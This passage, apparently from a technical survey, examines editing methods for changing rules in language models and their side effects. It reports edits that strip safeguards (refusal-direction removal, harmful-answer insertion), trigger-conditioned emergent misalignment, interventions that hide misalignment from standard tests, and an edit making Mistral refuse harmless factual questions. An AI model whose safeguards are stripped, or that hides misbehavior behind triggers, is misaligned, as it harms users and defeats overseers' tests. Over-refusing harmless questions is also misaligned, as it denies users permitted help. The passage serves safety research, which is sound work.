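1. Choose a layer. The original method corrupts the model's internal activations for the subject phrase, then looks for the layer where restoring them brings back the right answer.
2. Compute the key $k_*$, which is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject phrase, averaged over several texts.
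3. Find the value $v_*$. With all weights fixed, an algorithm adjusts the outgoing vector at that token until the model answers "Paris".
4. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and alters its output for other keys as little as possible.

The first step, finding the layer where a fact appears to be stored, matters less than it might seem. The Mamba paper cites earlier evidence that this layer is not always the best one to edit, and Ripa and Davies skipped the search and used a default layer.

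The last step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be a large sample of other keys, and let $C = KK^\top$. The matrix that satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ with the smallest total squared change on the sample is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one. Multiplying both sides by some other key $k$ gives the edit's side effects:

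$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Every other key therefore receives a share $s(k)$ of the same change. The share is 1 for the edited phrase. Ideally, it is also 1 for paraphrases of that phrase and 0 for everything else.

Suppose the developer edits the verdict on "Cheating on an exam" from "dishonesty" to "creativity", one of the edits in CounterMoral, Ripa and Davies's dataset of moral judgments. To keep the arithmetic short, the keys here have only two components, with $k_* = (1, 1)$, and $C$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. If "Copying answers during a test" has the key $(1, 0.2)$, its share is 0.36, and the model may well still call it dishonest. If "Cheating on taxes" has the key $(0.5, 1)$, its share is 0.9, and that verdict will probably change unintentionally. The keys are invented, but the formula is the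 real one, and its result depends on how the network represents the phrases, whether or not they mean the same thing.

### What changes when the target is a norm

ROME needs a subject, a relation and an object, and a fact has all three. CounterMoral keeps that form by using an action as the subject, a verb phrase as the relation and a one-word verdict as the object. Most behavioral rules don't fit it. The mental-health amendment covers everyone who describes an emotional difficulty, and no phrase recurs in all their messages. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves ROME and its successor MEMIT out of its experiments because both methods require an explicit entity, which a harmful request several sentences long may not contain.

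*Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) instead applies the same rank-one update to a key that represents the relation, which is closer to the form of a rule. But many subjects share a relation, so such an edit could easily affect subjects it wasn't meant to change.

The object also poses a difficulty. A verdict is one word, but compliance with a rule can take countless forms, and a model that has learned to call an action acceptable won't necessarily help with it. Editing what the model says about an action is therefore a separate task from editing what it does, and each needs its own test.

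### Keeping edits away from protected keys

ROME only keeps the change on other keys small, and small changes add up over many edits. Null-space methods, of which AlphaEdit is the best known, try to bring the change on a protected set of keys to zero. If the columns of $K_0$ are the protected keys, the method constructs a projection matrix $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$ and multiplies any proposed change $\Delta$ by it:

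$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the exam example, let every protected key be a multiple of $(1, 0)$. The projection then removes the first component of any key, so each phrase's share of the edit equals its second component. The protected keys have a share of 0. The reworded exam phrase has a share of 0.2, so the edit works even less well on the paraphrase than before. "Cheating on taxes" has a share of 1 because its key is not in the protected set. If the developer adds it, the protected keys span both dimensions, $P$ becomes zero and no edit is possible. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for edits. In practice, the method also lets edits use directions that the protected keys barely use, so the protection is only approximate.

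Like a replay store, the protected set for a rule change must cover the retained rules and leave out the old mental-health refusals. Keys from encyclopedia text protect factual recall but may not protect refusals.

### Leaving the weights alone

Some editing methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC stores each edit in a memory and trains a classifier to predict whether a new prompt falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second, smaller model answers using both the prompt and the edit. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the original model, which still has the old rule in full. SERAC suits behavioral rules better than ROME because a stored edit can be a sentence with exceptions. But the classifier has to identify which prompts the rule covers, which is the hard part of applying it. Its training data would need prompts near the edge of the rule's scope, such as "I feel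 low, is this clinical depression?"

SERAC is also awkward to run. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard software for serving language models doesn't accept the extra modules of SERAC or of GRACE, another method that adds parameters. The memory and the time spent searching it also grow with each edit.

In-context editing puts the new information in the prompt, either alone or, in a version called IKE, with demonstrations. The prompt has to overcome any contrary tendency in the weights. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this method on 20 proprietary models and found that edits toward ethical behavior worked much better than edits toward unethical behavior. Claude 3.7, o1 and o3 resisted the unethical edits more than the older Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. This resistance helps safety,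 but a developer who loosens a strongly trained rule might also meet it, even if the new rule is reasonable.

### Editing verdicts: CounterMoral

Ripa and Davies compared these methods in experiments they completed in 2024 and wrote up in 2025. Their dataset covers four ethical frameworks (deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism) with 300 specific actions in each. GPT-4 wrote the actions, the usual verdicts and the unusual ones that replaced them. The main experiments used GPT-2 XL and applied one edit at a time. These are the averages over all four frameworks, where 1 is a perfect score:

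| Method | Edited wording | Action reworded | Verb phrase reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

All of ROME's edits took effect, but nearly three-quarters failed when the action was worded differently. Ripa and Davies attribute this to ROME's dependence on the subject phrase. The last column supports their explanation, since ROME still scored 0.79 when the verb phrase was reworded and the action phrase stayed the same.

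They also suggest that models may store moral judgments more diffusely than facts, which would explain LoRA's lead. That is possible, but the subject phrase already accounts for most of ROME's trouble. Their claim that editing outperforms fine-tuning holds only against a baseline that trains one layer with a software library's default settings. LoRA, which is also a form of fine-tuning, did best.

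The near-zero locality scores mentioned earlier measure absolute changes in probability, so they can't show which method does the least damage. If a verdict word's probability started at 0.002, even a tenfold drop would be a change of only 0.0018.

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters and never went through post-training. It had no behavioral rules, only habits of phrasing. Even before the edit, the old verdict was barely more probable than the new one in care ethics and virtue ethics. Ripa and Davies repeated the ROME test on Llama-2-7B with a smaller set of 30 broad actions per framework. The score for reworded actions was 0.47, against 0.30 for GPT-2 XL on the same set. The larger model did better, but more than half of its edits still failed on a paraphrase.

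### Editing conduct

Huang and colleagues worked with newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and edited what a model would do as well as what it would call right. Their benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets. In one, a student discusses who contributed what to a finished group project, and the edit makes the model either share credit or exaggerate its own part. ROME and a method that fine-tunes only selected layers were the most effective at changing the model's answer to the edited scenario.

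This doesn't contradict CounterMoral, because the benchmark includes the subject phrase that ROME needs. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 shorten each scenario to a few words and then write an open question containing exactly those words, such as "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" Success on that question doesn't show that the edit would work on a colleague's long message about who did what on a project.

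Huang and colleagues' second result matters more for an amendment. A single edit also shifted the model's accuracy on unrelated moral scenarios, with malicious edits lowering it and benevolent edits raising it. They present this as a way to steer a model's overall morality, but their definition of a successful edit requires answers outside the edited scenario to stay the same. A developer amending one rule would therefore have to count the shift as damage, even when accuracy improves.

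Tests of general ability wouldn't have revealed it. After editing, Llama-3-8B's scores on factual yes-or-no questions and on textual inference stayed within about 1.2 points of their old values. (The mathematics score was 99.6% before editing, implausibly high for this model, so that comparison is of little use.)

Refusing harmful requests is closer to a behavioral rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark that combines 540 harmful questions with 48 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their editing method, DINM, takes one such request with a safe and an unsafe answer and finds the layer where the model's internal states for the two answers differ most. It then trains one weight matrix in that layer to make the safe answer more probable, with a KL penalty on an ordinary question to limit side effects. DINM solves ROME's main problem because it doesn't need a subject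 phrase.

It also appends a sentence asking the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable to every user message. The next table separates the two effects. It shows the percentage of safe answers, averaged over five tests that range from the edited request to new questions with new attacks.

| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.7 | 46.1 |
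| Added sentence only | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Edit only | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Both | 88.6 | 96.6 |

The edit accounts for most of the combined gain, but for both models the sentence alone achieves about half of it. Wang and colleagues also found that the Mistral score fell from 96.6% to 67.9% when they edited a randomly chosen layer.

Editing the model with one example also changed its responses to kinds of harm that the example didn't mention. An edit about offensive content, for instance, also made answers about physical harm safer. This helps a developer who wants more refusals everywhere, but the model also refuses harmless questions. After the edit, Mistral typically refused to say which city hosts the International Criminal Court, explaining that it had no opinions or biases. Its score on factual questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%, and it tended to repeat sentences. In a separate comparison,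 DPO, an ordinary preference training method, cut Mistral's factual score to 6.1%. A drop that large suggests a badly tuned baseline rather than a general weakness of DPO.

Edits that loosen a rule can be just as imprecise. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) treats refusal as a single direction in a model's internal representations and removes it. Llama-2-7B-Chat then responded to 53% of harmful prompts, up from 2%, and an edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded to 84%. Most knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed, though scores on a truthfulness test fell by 3 to 4 points. Because the edit in effect weakens every refusal rule at once, a developer who used it to permit supportive mental-health advice would also weaken the rule on explosives.

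### What edits do to other safety behavior

The first warning about this came in January 2024, when Hazra, Layek and colleagues made single ROME edits to Llama-2-7B-Chat (*Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*). Each edit inserted the answer to one harmful question. GPT-4 then judged the model's answers to other harmful questions, both on the same topic and on different ones.

Across the six topics in the researchers' own dataset, the average share of unethical answers on the edited topic rose from 28% to 59%. For conspiracy theories, it rose from 19.5% to 67.3%. On other topics, the average rose from 31% to 34%. On an older dataset of milder questions, the share rose from 22% to 25% on the edited topic and did not change on others.

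Hazra and colleagues describe the inserted answers as accurate but sensitive information, and conclude that even a correct edit can weaken a model's safeguards. But the answers were themselves unethical. An uncensored model wrote them, and the researchers kept only those that raised ethical concerns. The edit therefore removed a small part of the refusal rule, so the experiment provides little evidence about harmless edits. It's more informative about edits that permit one kind of answer, because that permission can spread to the rest of the topic. On other topics in their own dataset, between 12% and 16% of answers went from ethical to unethical, but nearly as many changed in the opposite direction, so much of this may be noise.

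Li, Liu and colleagues report that a few dozen harmless factual edits are enough to compromise a model's safety. Their evidence is indirect, because neither of their two tests checks whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. One has the model choose truthful answers from a list, and the other has it classify statements as toxic or not. Many editing methods also scored better after 100 edits, which the researchers attribute to severe disruption of the model's knowledge. If they are right, a damaged model can score well, which makes the test a poor measure of safety.

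*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that a factual edit mostly disturbs facts that the model represents similarly to the edited one, even if they have no logical connection to it. We would expect this from ROME's formula, because keys similar to the edited one get a larger share of the change. The researchers then retrained the model on the facts that had changed most, which by their measure reduced the side effects by 55% compared with the best existing method. After editing a behavioral rule, a developer could similarly test the rules that were meant to stay the same and retrain the model on those that changed most.

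### How many edits a model can take

A developer who has no single phrase to edit could try to cover a rule case by case. Covering fifty situations in ten wordings each would take 500 edits, and making that many edits is risky.

Li, Liu and colleagues found that on Llama-2-7B, most methods preserved general ability for fewer than 20 successive edits. One method, KN, seriously damaged the model in fewer than ten. Models edited with ROME deteriorated quickly after the first few dozen edits, while those edited with MEMIT or a related method, PMET, held up for hundreds. After 10,000 edits, models edited with any of these three methods produced only empty or random text. Models that had gone through instruction tuning declined more slowly. Among models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, larger ones also declined more slowly with ROME, but size made no difference with MEMIT.

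Wang, Gu and colleagues measured the same trend using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They calculated how much perplexity changed on facts outside the edit. The change was between −2 and 6 after one ROME edit, but ranged from 65 to over 1,000 after 50 edits, depending on which facts they edited and tested. With MEMIT, the change stayed within about 4 in either direction, even after 200 edits.

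MEMIT makes many edits in one operation and spreads them over several layers, which raises the practical limit from tens of edits to hundreds. It doesn't fix the problem with paraphrases. When Ripa and Davies used it to make 300 moral edits to GPT-2 XL at once, 93% of the new verdicts held when the action was worded as in the edit, but only 26% held when it was reworded, about the same as with ROME. Null-space methods should raise the limit further, since later edits can treat earlier ones as protected. But each protected edit uses up some of the remaining free directions, so a limit remains.

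The 500 mental-health edits would therefore be far too many for ROME and near the limit of what Li, Liu and colleagues consider safe for MEMIT. They would still miss most wordings the developer hadn't thought of. Speed isn't a strong reason to use them either. In the same researchers' tests, 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 120 hours on one graphics processor, or 43 seconds per edit.

### Which amendments suit an edit

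Direct editing is best suited to changing the model's verdict on one named thing. For example, if a legislature legalizes a substance, a developer may want the model to stop describing it as illegal. The substance's name appears in nearly every relevant prompt, the new answer is short, and a few edits can cover the common synonyms. The developer still has to check the model's verdicts on similar substances and whether its conduct has changed along with its description. These checks don't settle what else should follow from the new verdict.

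A general rule with exceptions is a poor candidate for ROME. Under the mental-health amendment, for example, the model should help with "I feel low, what might help?" but decline to diagnose when asked "I feel low, is this clinical depression?" If the developer uses "I feel low" as the subject phrase, the key is identical in both prompts, because a language model of this kind processes text from left to right and its internal state at "low" can't depend on the words that follow. The edit therefore adds the same vector to both. Later layers may still use that vector differently once the model processes the rest of the question, just as they can change the model's answer about the Space Needle's location to Paris without changing its answer about the height. But nothing in the update formula makes them do so, and the developer has no way to specify the exception.

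Methods without a subject phrase, such as DINM and the removal of the refusal direction, have the opposite weakness of changing the model's behavior far beyond the example. Neither of these two lets the developer draw a boundary between support and diagnosis, which the developer can do with training data that includes pairs of prompts on either side.

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) is more optimistic, claiming that editing can directly change abstract safety concepts, such as a policy on age-restricted content, orders of magnitude faster than alignment training. None of the experiments described here comes close to showing that, because a content policy consists largely of scope and exceptions. The evidence better supports the survey's more modest view that editing can complement alignment training but not replace it. An edit is a reasonable stopgap for a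 single named verdict, although in CounterMoral a small LoRA adapter made the same changes and handled paraphrases far better than ROME.

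## Whether the model applies the changed rule consistently

Suppose a developer has edited a model to describe a newly legalized substance as legal. If the model still refuses to tell adults where they can buy it, the change has spread too little. If the model also becomes more permissive about substances that are still illegal, the change has spread too far. Both are ripple effects, the changes that an edit causes, or should cause, in cases it did not directly address. To recognize either failure, the developer first has to decide what should follow from the edit.

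### What ought to follow from an amendment

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that editing a model's facts raises the unsolved philosophical problem of belief revision, which is how a rational agent should adjust its other beliefs when it accepts a new one. If the new belief contradicts old ones, the agent has to give some of them up, and philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing which but haven't agreed on one.

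In one of their examples, a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. The new fact doesn't determine which, so a test question about Obama's nationality has no definite correct answer. An edit also usually consists of only an input and an output, without the source, evidence or conversation that would help a person interpret it.

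The same difficulty arises with norms. Suppose a developer repeals the ban on stating doses of prescription drugs. Whether the model may now state a dose to a 15-year-old depends on why the ban existed. If earlier models got doses wrong and the new model is accurate, the repeal could cover everyone. If the ban protected people from misusing drugs, and the developer has decided to leave that risk to adults, the repeal should not cover minors. Training examples in which only adults ask about doses fit both readings.

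But unlike a fact, a rule has someone with the authority to decide what it covers. A written rule can state its exceptions and its rank among other rules. If the rulebook contains a separate rule for teenagers that takes priority over general defaults, the repeal leaves that rule in force and the 15-year-old still gets no dose. For many cases this adequately answers Hase and colleagues, because the developer can decide questions that no evidence could settle.

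The text still leaves some cases open. The model may have to guess a user's age, or a parent may ask about a dose for a child. An agent may fill in a refill form without telling anyone a dose. Two rules of equal rank may conflict. The developer can decide the common cases in advance and turn those decisions into test prompts. For the rest, a test should accept either reasonable answer.

A model can also miss the consequences of an edit even when they are well defined. Hase and colleagues trained a small model of 83 million parameters on statements about an artificial world with known dependencies, such as a person's place of study making some occupations more likely. They used a Bayesian model fitted to the same data to calculate how the language model should answer after each edit. The language model always got the edited statement right, but when the edit should also have changed a dependent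 answer, it gave the right one only 1% of the time.

That figure is weak evidence about commercial models, since a model this small lacks even basic logical ability. But Hase and colleagues' explanation could apply more widely. They argue that training teaches a model to predict text from a fixed body of data, and nothing in that process requires it to revise one belief when another changes.

### Too little spread in tests on facts

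*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the standard test of how far an edit spreads. It pairs each factual edit with questions whose answers should either change or stay the same, sorted under six criteria. The middle column below shows the paper's example, in which the musician Prince gains a fictitious sibling. The right-hand column shows an invented counterpart for the repealed ban on drug doses.

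| Criterion | Edit: Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling | Amendment: the model may state drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | It may correct a wrong dose that a user states |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | It may use a dose to work out how long a packet lasts |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a new sibling | A pharmacy assistant that follows the general rule on doses may state them too |
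| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | The change covers brand names and generic names |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | It still explains side effects, as before |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | It still refuses to help forge a prescription |

Cohen and colleagues applied three editing methods (ROME, MEMIT and MEND) to models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose original facts the model had known beforehand. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%. Accuracy was higher on questions that used an alias, at least 87% in every setting.

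Which criterion is hardest depends on the method. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on both kinds of composition, while MEND scored 39.1% on logical generalization but only 17.0% and 13.6% on the two kinds of composition. This may be why later papers disagree. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the hardest category, whereas *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports the worst results on two-step questions, and results that fall further as steps are added.

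The same edits also affected facts they should have left unchanged. Accuracy on relation specificity, which tests such facts, was between 34% and 39% for the three methods on GPT-2 XL. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, the model had kept its original answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it gave no real answer, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and in the rest its answer was wrong or unrelated. A developer testing an amended rule should therefore record what the model does when it fails to follow the rule, because confusion and persistence of the old rule need different fixes.

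Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any change to the weights. It beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA, averaged over the benchmark's three parts. But GPT-3 with the fact in its prompt scored only 31% to 69% on logical generalization, partly because it often declined to answer. These models are old, and newer ones may reason better from a prompt.

Edits to facts about popular subjects were especially unlikely to carry over to related facts. When GPT-J was edited with ROME, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, whose facts connect to many others. A general behavioral rule is probably more like a fact about a popular subject, because it affects many situations.

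Wang, Gu and colleagues tested whether an edit mainly affects facts that are logically close to it. They arranged about 30,000 facts in two graphs, one linking facts that share a person, place or thing and the other linking facts that the model represents similarly. They then measured how edits changed the model's perplexity (higher is worse) on these facts. After 200 MEMIT edits in one region of the first graph, perplexity fell by 0.7 on facts directly linked to an edit and rose by 2.6 on facts with no link. The similarity graph showed the expected pattern of more harm to closer facts, with perplexity rising by 1.2 on direct neighbours and falling by 0.8 on unlinked facts.

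With ROME, however, the similarity graph did not predict which facts the edits would damage more. After 50 edits, perplexity had risen by 82 on neighbouring facts and by 90 on unlinked ones. So a developer shouldn't choose which retained rules to test only by their place in the rulebook, or only by their similarity inside the model. The test should also include a random sample of distant rules.

### From facts to rules

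A rule change can be incomplete in further ways. The mildest test is rewording, and most of ROME's moral edits in CounterMoral failed when the action was worded differently. A model may also state the new rule but still act on the old one.

Models don't always act on the values they state, even when nobody has changed their rules. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the values that six models stated with their choices among 14,784 actions linked to those values. The two matched poorly, and the size of the gap varied by value, culture and topic. A developer who finds such a gap after an update should therefore check whether it existed before.

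Reasoning before answering does not reliably close the gap between what a model states and what it does. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had proprietary and open models state their values, reason about a situation and then write the dialogue that followed. Across 4,941 scenarios, the dialogue often departed from the stated values even after this reasoning. For edited facts, *RIPPLECOT* proposes written reasoning to help a model work out what follows from an edit, which is plausible when the problem is a missing logical step. For a changed rule, the developer should run the conflict cases with and without reasoning, and score the final answer rather than the reasoning.

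A change made in one language can also fail to carry over to another. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, edited facts in Baichuan, a bilingual model, in either Chinese or English, and the model performed poorly when asked about them in the other language. If the same happens with rules, Chinese-speaking users would still get bare referrals after a mental-health amendment trained in English, and an English test would not reveal the problem. Translating the conflict cases is an easy precaution.

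An agent that applies the amended rule inconsistently is more likely to break it during a long task, because the rule matters at more steps. If the agent applies the rule correctly 95% of the time, and a task has 20 steps at which the rule matters, it completes only 36% of tasks without a violation, assuming independent errors. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figure could be higher, and the developer has to run whole tasks to measure it. There is little direct evidence on amended rules in agent tasks. Liu and colleagues trained agents on one business policy, and those agents mostly failed when the prompt contained a different one, but this may be because they had lost the ability to use policy text at all.

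### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a change that spreads too far is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations that weren't about programming.

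*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of the answers from the model trained on insecure code were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% were on 48 questions fixed in advance. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. That model became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

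Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with training that let models exploit flaws in their scoring, and even with unpopular aesthetic preferences. Most kept the original way of measuring it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, with 3,202 prompts for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and left out prompts on the subject of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so a developer who tracks only one score could miss a shift from one kind of failure to another.

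For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. This suggests that bad answers cause the damage, rather than fine-tuning on a sensitive subject, which is reassuring for a developer making a legitimate amendment. But each model was trained only once, and the controls didn't involve reversing a rule. When a rule is loosened, the model is trained on acceptable answers that it previously learned to avoid as violations, and the controls don't show how it would generalize from those.

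### Training toward one value moves others

Experiments with ordinary character traits are closer to amending a rule. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) chose 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking, and strengthened one at a time in three models. They used prompts, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, or reinforcement learning, and then measured all the other traits. The average shift in the other traits was about a quarter of the shift in the intended one, measured in standard deviations after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scoring scale. Stronger training shifted the other traits more.

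Some of these side effects would be hard to guess. Fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Training in virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Each combination was run only once, so individual numbers are uncertain, but Hunter and colleagues list only effects that went in the same direction in all three models.

Part of the movement was unrelated to the chosen trait. Across many runs, Qwen3.5-9B drifted toward its base model, the version that has only been pretrained. A developer can separate this drift from the effect of an amendment by fine-tuning a second copy on a similar amount of neutral data.

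How the developer scores the answers can determine whether a side effect is good or bad. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports using reinforcement learning to emphasize or suppress each of 20 randomly chosen values. When no value was emphasized or suppressed, models agreed inappropriately with users in 37.9% of cases. Emphasizing "self-expression" produced more such agreement than suppressing it, while emphasizing "clinical precision" or "realistic expectations" produced less. The mental-health amendment calls for supportive answers, so a scoring guide that rewards only warmth could make the model more sycophantic. The guide should also penalize agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs.

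Human psychology only partly predicts these links. *Value Portrait* (2025) steered GPT-4o toward valuing power, and the model's score for universalism fell by 1.10 while its score for achievement rose by 0.49, as a standard theory of human values predicts. In Hunter and colleagues' larger comparison, correlations between human traits predicted the side effects of fine-tuning only weakly (rank correlation 0.32). For cooperation and harmful requests, the correlations predicted the opposite of what happened.

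Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well, at up to 0.35. Putting the trait in the system prompt and measuring the other traits reached 0.58, and fine-tuning other models on the same trait reached 0.71. Before any training, a developer can therefore get a rough preview of a rule change's side effects by stating the new rule in the prompt and running the full set of tests.

### Why a change spreads

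One explanation looks at the gradients of individual cases. If a training step of size $\eta$ follows the gradient that raises the probability $P(x)$ of one answer, the probability $P(y)$ of another changes by approximately

$$\Delta P(y) \approx \eta\,\nabla P(x)\cdot\nabla P(y) = \eta\,\|\nabla P(x)\|\,\|\nabla P(y)\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The closer the cosine is to 1, the more of the change carries over, whether or not it should. Qin and colleagues found that this cosine correlated with how well factual edits reached their logical consequences, by as much as 0.85.

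One failure that Qin and colleagues found is consistent with this formula. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the plain and negated statements were very similar, so the edit changed both answers. The paper's abstract links this failure to low similarity, but its own analysis shows high similarity. This is a serious weakness for behavioral rules, which are full of negations and exceptions. For facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the cosine similarity of the gradients and the results of the edit, so the cosine may be of little use for finding rules that an update will damage by accident.

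A second account concerns where the model represents a prompt before training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the center of the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations. Prompts farther from the center tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because it uses the layer of each network that gave the best result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning which questions would later get worse answers.

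The distance-based account predicts that format matters as well as content. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as programming tasks with the same content, misalignment on ordinary questions fell by about half on average. If the account is right, side effects of the mental-health amendment would appear mainly in other requests for advice, such as those about doses or money, and much less in programming.

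According to a third account, the model infers a general character from the examples. Flawed code suggests a careless or malicious author, and the model then behaves like that author elsewhere. This would explain why a classroom setting for the same code made such a difference. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) also supports this account. Models trained on reactions that reflect a belief also chose that belief more often in forms of expression absent from the training. The increase was 39 percentage points on the third of test items that most resembled the training text and 15 points on the third that resembled it least.

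Nadaf looked for such a character inside Qwen2.5-14B. He gave the model identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and extracted the directions in which its activations differed. When he blocked these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added them to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. But the control that presented insecure code as teaching material did not work in this model. After 375 training steps, the versions trained with that framing gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the same code without it.

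Li and colleagues reject the character explanation. They found that models trained on bad medical advice and on insecure code had shifted in nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.04). Prompting a model to play an evil persona also produced harm unrelated to distance. These results count against a complete switch to one evil persona, but they don't rule out a weaker version in which the examples suggest a character and the model applies it mostly to similar prompts.

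If the character account is right, training on two sets of answers that permit exactly the same things, one attentive to the user's situation and the other offhand, should affect the model's responses to unrelated prompts differently. If only distance matters, the difference should be small. A developer can check this by training a copy of the model on each set, with identical prompts and format.

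### Remedies

Some evidence suggests that giving reasons along with the rule helps a change spread further. In experiments by de la Fuente and Conmy, a sentence stating the rule made a model apply it far beyond the subject of its training, although an irrelevant sentence produced much of the same gain. When a rule is amended, the reason could also resolve the ambiguity about the 15-year-old by showing whether the old ban was about accuracy or misuse. Rakshit and colleagues found a gap between reasoning and action, which is a reason not to judge success by how well the model explains the rule.

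Researchers have tried to limit unwanted spread with inoculation prompting, in which the developer changes the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behavior. Hunter and colleagues report that this reduces emergent misalignment, perhaps because the answer is then less surprising and teaches the model less about its own character. A developer could similarly write in the training prompts that current policy permits stating doses. The model might then apply the new rule only when the prompt mentions it, which is why deliberative alignment removes the rule from the prompt before fine-tuning. Testing the model without the policy statement in the prompt would show how much of the intended change remains.

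Other remedies change the training itself. Nadaf's method of blocking directions also removed the narrow behavior the training was meant to teach, so it is of little use for amending a rule. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Domingues and colleagues note that penalties on change and restricted adapters reduce emergent misalignment without removing it, and that some interventions only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when the prompt contains certain cues.

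The rationale for training on boundary cases is clear, but there is less direct evidence that it works. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer an adult's question about doses but still refuse a minor's, and the gradients of the two refusal scores have equal length and a cosine of 0.9. A step that lowers the adult's score by 1 unit also lowers the minor's by 0.9. Adding examples of refusing the minor, with a weight of 0.9, cancels the effect on the minor's score. The adult's score then falls by only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ units per step, so the change takes about five times as many steps. The gradients may become less similar as training continues, which would speed up the change. Boundary pairs can therefore preserve the exception, but the developer needs enough of them, and enough training, to change the answer for adults as well.

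## What remains of the old rule, and whether it comes back

An updated model can pass every test and still contain some of the old rule. The conflict cases will show the residue that affects behavior, such as when the model still only refers a user who feels low to a professional. Other residue appears only when someone trains the model again or looks inside it. This hidden residue matters because developers often update their models, and a later update could bring the old rule back by accident. Developers sometimes also restore the old rule deliberately, to reverse an amendment.

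### Old behavior under a new policy

Barreto and colleagues use the term alignment inertia for old behavior that persists despite an explicit instruction to change it. They measure it as $1 - \text{OSR}$, where the override success rate (OSR) is the share of conflict cases on which the model changes its decision. They imposed their looser and stricter policies on health claims and hate-speech posts in two ways. In one set of tests, the policy appeared only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business puts before a conversation. In the other, they trained a LoRA adapter on examples labelled according to the policy.

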